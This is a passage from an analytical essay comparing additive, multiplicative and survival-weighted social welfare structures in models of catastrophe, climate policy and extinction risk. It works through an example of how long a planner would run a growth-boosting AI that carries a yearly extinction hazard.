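For the multiplicative planner, the same unit adds u'(c) to total utility, but additions count for less as U approaches its ceiling. They count at the expected value of e^(−ε × total utility), which works out to μ/(μ + θ). Dividing by this smaller number gives

u / [μ × u'(c)].

The multiplicative price is therefore (μ + θ)/μ, or 1 + θ/μ, times the additive one.

So the multiplicative planner does not regard collapse as a larger loss than the additive planner does. With constant consumption, the two planners agree on every gamble over how long society lasts. At θ = 1.5 percent, both consider an even chance of lasting forever or collapsing now as good as 46 certain years. They disagree about how much consumption to give up for survival, because the multiplicative planner gains so little from extra consumption.

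The price u/[μ × u'(c)] does not contain ε, and an additive planner with no pure time preference would pay the same amount. Raising ε makes the planner more averse to collapse but also raises the discount rate, and here the two effects cancel. The extra caution comes from matching the market interest rate without pure time preference, which would reduce the value of everything that ruin destroys.

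The table shows what each planner would pay, per unit of hazard removed, measured in years of today's welfare.

| Hazard per year | Additive planner, θ = 1.5% | Multiplicative planner | Ratio, θ = 1.5% | Ratio, θ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 67 | 100,000 | 1,501 | 101 |
| 0.01% | 66 | 10,000 | 151 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 1,000 | 16 | 2 |
| 1% | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

At a hazard of 0.001 percent a year, society lasts 100,000 years on average, and the additive planner's time preference gives almost all of that future very little weight. At 1 percent, society lasts only a century on average, so there is much less distant future to discount.

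### What the choice does to climate policy

Bommier and colleagues test the difference in a simplified version of DICE, the climate model that Sterner and Persson used. The additive planner has a pure time preference of 1.5 percent, and the background hazard of collapse is 0.001 percent a year. Atmospheric carbon adds to that hazard. On the low-risk schedule, tripling carbon from its pre-industrial level adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual hazard. On the high-risk schedule, every addition is 100 times larger. After a collapse, people live on about $1,000 a year, 85 percent below the starting level, and nothing done beforehand can help them.

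| Planner | Low-risk schedule | High-risk schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | No clean technology; carbon stays close to the path with no climate policy | No clean technology in the first years; hazard from carbon about 0.02% a year by 2100 |
| Multiplicative | Clean technology after 15 periods; carbon never reaches twice its pre-industrial level | Clean technology at once, at a cost of about 40% of output; hazard from carbon below 0.001% a year |

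The additive planner's path under high risk is close to the multiplicative planner's path under low risk. Switching from additive to multiplicative preferences therefore changes policy about as much as multiplying the risk by 100. Under high risk, the multiplicative planner accepts that neither consumption nor carbon will rise above its 2010 level.

The severity of the collapse matters about as much. Lowering consumption after the collapse from $1,000 to $500 makes little difference, but lowering it to $10, which Bommier and colleagues associate with human extinction, changes policy as much as moving from the low-risk to the high-risk schedule. This is because, in their utility function with γ = 2.1, the gap in utility between normal life and life after the collapse roughly doubles when consumption falls to $500 and grows about 160-fold when it falls to $10. An additive planner who expects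 extinction therefore behaves much like a multiplicative planner who expects severe poverty.

When Bommier and colleagues lower pure time preference to 0.1 percent and refit both models, the two planners follow nearly the same path. The additive planner's path shifts towards the multiplicative planner's, which hardly changes. This fits the formula, in which pure time preference causes most of the disagreement.

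The 2014 version of the paper by Bommier and colleagues has the same parameters and the same 1 + θ/μ result. The abstract of the 2015 version drops the 100-fold comparison and describes risk reduction only as being worth much more to the multiplicative planner. The value of ε, listed as 0.0014 in the 2013 and 2014 versions, is also worth checking before rebuilding the model. With the paper's utility function, period utility cannot exceed 0.91, so matching a time preference of 1.5 percent requires an ε of at least 0.0165. The close match between the simulated growth paths suggests that the error is in the table, not the simulations.

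The effect is much smaller when the catastrophe leaves the economy running. *Optimal climate policy under tipping risk and temporal risk aversion* (2023) considers a tipping point that permanently raises the economic damage from climate change by 10 percent. Aversion to risk over total welfare then raises the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions, by 30 percent.

### How much depends on a tiny hazard

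The ratio of 1,501 depends on a background hazard of one in 100,000 a year. Nobody can measure a hazard that small for a collapse of civilisation. With a guess of 0.1 percent, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today's risk, the ratio would fall to 16.

The multiplicative planner's everyday choices also depend on very unlikely events. In most histories society lasts so long that total welfare is already near its ceiling, and extra consumption today adds almost nothing. With a hazard of 0.001 percent, 95 percent of the value of extra consumption comes from histories that end within 200 years, which have a combined probability of 0.2 percent. If the hazard were exactly zero, the planner would not discount at all, yet any positive hazard brings the discount rate to at least 1.5 percent. Market interest rates seem unlikely to reflect society's attitude to such remote possibilities,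 which weakens the case for using them to choose ε.

The formula also makes it puzzling that the two planners agree closely at a time preference of 0.1 percent. They should agree when θ is small compared with the hazard, but 0.1 percent is 100 times the background hazard, and the ratio there is 101.

A limited time horizon may explain the discrepancy. Bommier and colleagues solve their model for a finite number of periods, with end conditions for capital and carbon. If welfare stopped counting after 200 years, the ratio at the background hazard would fall from 1,501 to about 20 with θ = 1.5 percent, and from 101 to 1.2 with θ = 0.1 percent. According to a summary of Bommier and colleagues' work on the Paris School of Economics website, the multiplicative value of risk reduction is around ten times the standard one, which is much closer to the 200-year results than to those from the full formula.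 If this explanation is right, the simulations understate how much the planners differ when the future is very long.

### Is a certain loss better than a gamble?

The formula can also combine the welfare of different people. A planner who uses it prefers 100 certain deaths to a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths, although the expected number is the same. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define this catastrophe aversion as a preference for a narrower spread of possible death tolls around the same average. A planner with the opposite preference is catastrophe accepting, and the standard additive planner is neutral.

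Ralph Keeney and Peter Fishburn, who worked on the mathematics of public risk in the 1980s, considered catastrophe aversion the more natural assumption. Bommier and Zuber (2008) agree in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* They also see an advantage in how it treats generations, because a multiplicative planner gives every generation the same weight, as critics of pure time preference demand, and still discounts future consumption.

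Some precautions already reflect this attitude. The American president and vice president do not travel together, even though flying separately makes it more likely that at least one of them will die. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. He would deal with the larger threat first, because losing two thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people.

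That argument is based on harm beyond the deaths, such as the breakdown of institutions. A planner could count this harm in the survivors' welfare and remain risk-neutral over the total. The case for ε therefore has to rest on the claim that a wide spread of possible totals is bad even after the planner has counted everything that happens in each outcome.

Keeney also proved that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with sharing risk fairly. Suppose one person faces a 20 percent risk of death and another faces none. Giving each an independent 10 percent risk is fairer and leaves the expected number of deaths at 0.2, but it creates a 1 percent chance that both die. Rheinberger and Treich note that the proof assumes independent risks, so the conflict need not arise when sharing risk more fairly does not make people more likely to die together.

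Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, reaches the opposite view by starting from inequality between those who live and those who die. For each possible outcome, his method finds the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it, then averages those levels over the outcomes. Suppose there are two people, and each has a utility of 1 if they live and 0 if they die. A gamble in which both live or both die, with equal probability, scores 0.5. If exactly one of them will die, the average utility is also 0.5, but the outcome is unequal, and a version of the method based on square roots scores it at 0.25. The planner therefore prefers the gamble that may kill both.

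The economist Thomas Schelling gave a more personal reason for sharing a fate. Suppose a family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes has a hidden defect. Each member faces the same risk however they split up among the planes, but flying together almost removes the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

Both attitudes can lead a planner to override what everyone prefers. Suppose 100 people each have a utility of 1 if they live. With ε = 0.1, a multiplicative planner would rather expose each person to an independent 10 percent risk of death than accept a 0.1 percent risk that all die together, even though everyone is far safer with the shared risk. Under the square-root version of Fleurbaey's method, the planner would accept a shared risk of up to 19 percent to avoid independent risks of 10 percent.

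For extinction, catastrophe aversion seems easier to defend than its opposite. Schelling's argument depends on the grief of survivors, which extinction prevents only by killing everyone who could feel it. The equality of everyone dying together does little to make up for the loss of all later generations. But an additive planner's continuation value already includes concern for those generations, so that concern does not show that ε should be large. Bommier and colleagues argue that economists should not rule out catastrophe aversion merely because the additive form is easier to use, though they do not claim that the multiplicative form is right. Their criticism is fair when applied to models that never mention the additive assumption.

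### What do people prefer?

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys that asked people to choose between policies affecting other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, 3 to catastrophe aversion and 3 are mixed. In a study of the London Underground, 67 percent of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse.

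Results vary with the kind of danger. A Japanese study found aversion to catastrophic nuclear accidents, and 22 senior French officials responsible for local safety also gave strongly averse answers. In another study, 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one person for certain rather than expose each of 100 people to an independent 1 percent risk. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose to expose all 100 to the risk instead.

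Wording can reverse people's answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programs to fight a disease threatening 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. The certain program was chosen by 72 percent of participants when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22 percent when they were described as deaths. In a later study that gave both numbers, 43 percent favoured the certain program.

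Rheinberger and Treich think that dislike of inequality may be the most important reason for catastrophe acceptance, since many people do not want to doom an unlucky few. Another possible cause is numbness to large numbers, which makes the thousandth death seem less important than the first. The difference matters for policy because a planner might respect concern for the unlucky few as a moral reason, while numbness looks more like a mistake.

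The surveys count against the claim that catastrophe aversion is common sense, but they provide little evidence about extinction. Most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and even the one with the highest toll, up to 200 million, leaves most of humanity alive.

### Is a 10 percent chance of extinction like losing 10 percent of people?

Notes from Jones's 2023 talk at Markus Academy explain why his planner treats these two prospects alike. A total utilitarian values a world in proportion to its population and a gamble in proportion to the chance of survival, so multiplying either the population or the chance of survival by 0.9 has the same effect.

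A multiplicative planner would disagree, and how much again depends on the background hazard. Suppose period utility is proportional to the number of people alive, deaths reduce the population permanently, and, as before, ε matches a pure time preference of 1.5 percent.

| Background hazard per year | Certain death toll as bad as a 10% chance of extinction | Chance of extinction as bad as 10% of people dying |
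|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% of people | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 64% of people | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 94% of people | 0.07% |
| 0.001% | 99.4% of people | 0.007% |

At the background hazard in the climate simulations, this planner would let more than 99 percent of humanity die to avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction. The future is so long that even a tiny remnant would accumulate nearly as much welfare as the ceiling allows. Few people who consider extinction especially bad would accept that trade. They might accept a figure much closer to the 22 percent in the top row, but an ε chosen to match interest rates gives that result only if the background hazard is already severe.

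Fleurbaey's method has the opposite effect. In its square-root version, the certain death of 10 percent of people is as bad as a 19 percent chance that everyone dies, because the certain loss falls on some people and spares the rest.

Jones's planner could also rank extinction as worse without being averse to risk over total welfare, if survivors could rebuild the population. In his model, losing 10 percent of people is as bad as a 10 percent chance of extinction only if the loss is permanent. If the population instead climbed steadily back to its former path over fifty years, and the planner discounted at the 2 percent effective rate in Jones's richer model, the loss would be as bad as a 3.7 percent chance of extinction.

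## What does each structure say about the same gamble with AI?

In the running example, an AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Jones's simple model makes the structures easy to compare because the planner chooses only how many years to run the AI, and everything else can stay the same. The survival-weighted results below for γ = 1 and γ = 2 are Jones's, and the other figures are original calculations.

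### The calculation step by step

Set today's consumption at 1. Three utility functions fit the example:

- Linear (γ = 0): u(c) = 5 + c
- Logarithmic (γ = 1): u(c) = 6 + log c
- γ = 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Each gives a utility of 6 today. In each, 10 percent growth initially adds utility at a rate of 0.10 a year.

**Fixed loss.** An analyst who sets L at today's utility subtracts an expected loss of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 for each year of use. With linear utility the yearly gain is 0.10 × c, which keeps growing, and with log utility it stays at 0.10, so in both cases the analyst never stops the AI. With γ = 2 the gain is 0.10/c, which falls to 0.06 when c = 1.67, so the analyst stops the AI after log(1.67)/0.10 = 5.1 years.

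Under Jones's survival-weighted rule, the planner stops when v(c) = g/δ = 10. The planner reaches this point after 40 years with log utility and after 4.5 years with γ = 2. With linear utility, v(c) = 1 + 5/c, which falls from 6 towards 1 as people grow richer. It never reaches 10, so the planner never stops.

**Time-average growth.** With the AI off, consumption in Jones's simple model stays constant, so growth is zero. That beats the minus infinity that any positive hazard scores, and the planner never starts. (A background hazard would leave the two options tied.)

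**Multiplicative preferences.** This planner needs two more numbers. Let the background hazard μ be 0.1 percent a year, and choose ε so that εu(c) is 1 percent at today's consumption. In the model of Bommier and colleagues, a society with constant consumption then has a continuation value of u/(μ + εu). The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c) / (μ + εu(c)), where c = e^(gT).

Running the AI a little longer raises utility at the rate g × c × u'(c), and each unit of utility adds μ/(μ + εu)² to the continuation value. The cost is δ times the whole continuation value. At the stopping point the two are equal:

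g × c × u'(c) × μ / (μ + εu)² = δ × u / (μ + εu).

Multiplying both sides by (μ + εu)² and dividing by μ × c × u'(c) gives

g = δ × v(c) × (μ + εu) / μ, or v(c) × (1 + εu(c)/μ) = g/δ.

At today's consumption, the left side of the last equation is 6 × (1 + 0.01/0.001) = 66. The right side is 10, so the planner doesn't start. With log utility or γ = 2, the hazard would have to be below 0.10/66, or 0.15 percent a year.

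| Structure | Linear utility | Log utility | γ = 2 | Highest yearly hazard for starting, log utility or γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss of 6 | Never stops | Never stops | Stops after 5.1 years | 1.67% |
| Survival-weighted | Never stops | Stops after 40 years | Stops after 4.5 years | 1.67% |
| Multiplicative preferences | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts | 0.15% |
| Time-average growth | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts | None |

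The multiplicative planner refuses the gamble even with linear utility, because total welfare cannot exceed 1/ε, or 600. Expected welfare is already 6/0.011 = 545, so growth can raise it by at most 10 percent.

### Same start, different stop

The fixed-loss and survival-weighted models give the same answer on whether to start because L equals today's utility. In both, the first moment of use brings a gain of 0.10 and an expected loss of 0.06. An analyst who set L at 3 in the fixed-loss model would start at any hazard up to 3.3 percent, twice the limit in the survival-weighted model.

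The two models give different stopping times because the loss from extinction rises with consumption in one and stays at 6 in the other. How much this matters depends on how far utility can still rise.

| γ | Ceiling on utility (today = 6) | Years of use, fixed loss | Years of use, survival-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No limit | 40 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 51 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

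With γ = 1.1, utility still has an upper bound, but the bound is so high that the fixed-loss analyst runs the AI for more than twice as long. So the disagreement is large when utility is unbounded or has a very high bound, and small at the values of γ that make Jones's planner cautious.

### Changing the hazard and the value of life

The next table repeats the calculation at other hazards. It leaves out time-average growth, which gives the same answer in every row.

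| Yearly hazard | Log utility: fixed loss | Log utility: survival-weighted | Log utility: multiplicative | γ = 2: fixed loss | γ = 2: survival-weighted | γ = 2: multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No limit | 940 years | 15 years | 28 years | 27 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.5% | No limit | 140 years | Never starts | 12 years | 11 years | Never starts |
| 1% | No limit | 40 years | Never starts | 5.1 years | 4.5 years | Never starts |
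| 1.5% | No limit | 6.7 years | Never starts | 1.1 years | 0.9 years | Never starts |
| 2% | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

At 2 percent the yearly charge is 0.12, which exceeds the gain of 0.10, so the fixed-loss and survival-weighted models both refuse. Doubling the hazard therefore removes the largest disagreement in the table. At 1 percent with log utility, one planner stops after 40 years and the other never stops, but at 2 percent neither begins. (The figure of 940 years should not be taken literally, since consumption would have to grow more than 10^40-fold.)

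Linear utility is an exception. A planner who looked only one year ahead would refuse a 2 percent hazard, but v(c) falls as consumption rises, so later years of use offer a better trade-off than the first. In the survival-weighted model, a planner who could commit to more than about 4.4 years of use would gain overall, and would gain more by never stopping. The same is true at any hazard below the 10 percent growth rate.

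The value of a year of life is easier to measure than the hazard, but small revisions to it can also reverse the decision. Jones estimated that a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption by dividing $250,000 by consumption of about $40,000 per person. In the later paper on safety spending, Jones keeps the value of a life at $10 million but uses consumption of about $56,000, which would lower the ratio to 4.5. At 4.5, the survival-weighted planner would accept even a 2 percent hazard, though only for about five years with log utility and less than one year with γ = 2.

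The result also depends on how consumption would grow without the AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, spreads the risk over time and lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year when the AI is off. In a case with nearly logarithmic utility, this cuts the best length of time to use the AI from 37 years to 15. The effect is much smaller if AI brings very fast growth, because ordinary growth afterwards adds little.

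Ordinary growth also gives the discount rate a role that it doesn't have in Jones's simple model. With log utility, if g₀ is growth without AI and r is the discount rate, the planner stops when

u(c) + g₀/r = (g − g₀)/δ.

In the running case, the right side is 8. At a discount rate of 4 percent, g₀/r is 0.5, so the planner stops after 15 years, when utility reaches 7.5. At 2 percent the planner stops after 10 years, and at 1 percent the planner doesn't start.

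### When does structure matter more than the numbers?

If L is set correctly, a fixed loss and survival weighting lead to the same decision on whether to start. With log utility or γ = 2, starting is worthwhile if g is greater than δ × v(c), and in the running case g is 1.67 times as large. The decision would reverse if growth fell from 10 to below 6 percent, or if either the hazard or the value of life rose by more than two thirds. Nobody knows the growth or the risk from advanced AI that accurately, so an analyst would do better to work on those estimates than on the choice between these two structures.

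The same is true of the decision to stop when γ is 2. Switching from survival weighting to a fixed loss extends AI use from 4.5 to 5.1 years. Lowering the hazard from 1 percent to 0.94 percent in the survival-weighted model would have the same effect, and no estimate of extinction risk is nearly that precise.

The choice of structure matters more with log utility. The survival-weighted planner won't run the AI forever at any positive hazard, whereas the fixed-loss analyst will at any hazard below 1.67 percent. A fixed loss is therefore not a harmless simplification when log utility is used over a long period.

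Multiplicative preferences change even the decision to start. At today's consumption, they have the same effect as multiplying the hazard by 11, the value of 1 + θ/μ when pure time preference is 1 percent. But this factor depends on a very uncertain number.

| Background hazard per year | Effect on the AI hazard | Highest AI hazard for starting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 101 times | 0.017% |
| 0.1% | 11 times | 0.15% |
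| 1% | 2 times | 0.83% |
| 1.5% | 1.67 times | 1% |

The planner would start the AI in the running example only if society already faced a hazard of at least 1.5 percent a year from other dangers. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the choice of structure matters more than any of the changes to growth or the value of life considered above.

The choice of structure matters about as much as the disagreement among well-known people about the danger. Growiec and Prettner link one scenario to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low risk estimate and another to Elon Musk's higher one. The first has a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. In the second, both chances are 10 percent. With log utility, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, their planner would give up 25 percent of consumption every year to remove the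 smaller risks and 94 percent to remove the larger ones.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that in their standard utility function, one parameter sets both how much people want to even out consumption over time and how willing humanity is to risk extinction. They suggest using more general preferences in future work, and the multiplicative results show that doing so could change the answer a great deal.

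Counting additional people can matter as much as any of these structures. Houlden points out that if AI raises population growth by n, and the planner values people in proportion to their number, the stopping rule becomes v(c) = g/(δ − n). In the running case, half a percentage point of extra population growth halves the effective hazard, which extends use from 40 to 140 years with log utility and from 4.5 to 11 years with γ = 2. With a full percentage point, the planner never stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that progress can reduce existing dangers. Their argument works the same way if each year of AI use removes some risk that society would otherwise face later.

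### What to check in a published model

The loss from ruin may be a sum of money, the remaining lives of people alive today, or the whole future, and a model's results are hard to interpret without knowing which. Jones's main results on safety spending, for example, include only the remaining lives of people alive today, each valued at about 180 years of consumption. It also helps to check whether the lost future includes the growth that would have happened without AI.

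Jones notes that the figure of 180 should be higher if AI speeds up growth. This has a limited effect in the spending model, because people pay for safety out of today's consumption and γ is 2. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption today, even unlimited growth could raise that year's utility only to 5.5, an increase of about 22 percent. Leaving out growth could cause a serious error in a model with log utility that runs for decades.

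Stating only that AI carries "a 1 percent risk" leaves out whether the risk is linked from year to year, which can reverse a model's recommendation. Suppose the first year of use settles whether the AI is safe, with a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone and no danger afterwards. The survival-weighted planner with γ = 2 would then run it forever instead of stopping after 4.5 years, and the total risk would be 1 percent instead of 4.4 percent. The multiplicative planner with γ = 2, who refuses a 1 percent risk that recurs every year, would accept this single risk if it brought at least 14 years of growth.

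A planner may not be able to choose fast growth and a low hazard together, because, as Jones observes, the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten humanity. If a weaker AI halves both growth and the hazard, g/δ is still 10. The planner runs it for twice as long and ends up with the same consumption and the same total risk.

Growiec and Prettner show how much this kind of link can matter. With γ = 1.5, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, their planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 0.28 percent, or a lasting hazard that levels off at no more than about 0.009 percent a year. These limits are nearly equivalent, because at that discount rate the yearly hazard reduces the value of the future by about 0.3 percent. If the hazard instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, they find that the planner should never develop the AI.

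Papers often set the zero point of utility in a footnote or a calibration table, where it is easy to miss. With Growiec and Prettner's zero at bare subsistence and γ = 1.5, today's utility is 99.5 percent of its maximum, so even infinite consumption could not justify a one-off risk above 0.5 percent.

With their zero point, a year of life is worth 10.8 years of consumption under log utility. That exceeds the g/δ of 10 in the running case, so a survival-weighted planner who would run the AI for 40 years under Jones's calibration would never start it. With γ = 1.5, the highest hazard at which the planner would start falls from 1.67 to 0.023 percent a year, a larger change than multiplicative preferences cause. Comparing u(c)/(u'(c) × c) at today's consumption with what people pay to reduce risks to their own lives shows the zero point's effect in any such model.
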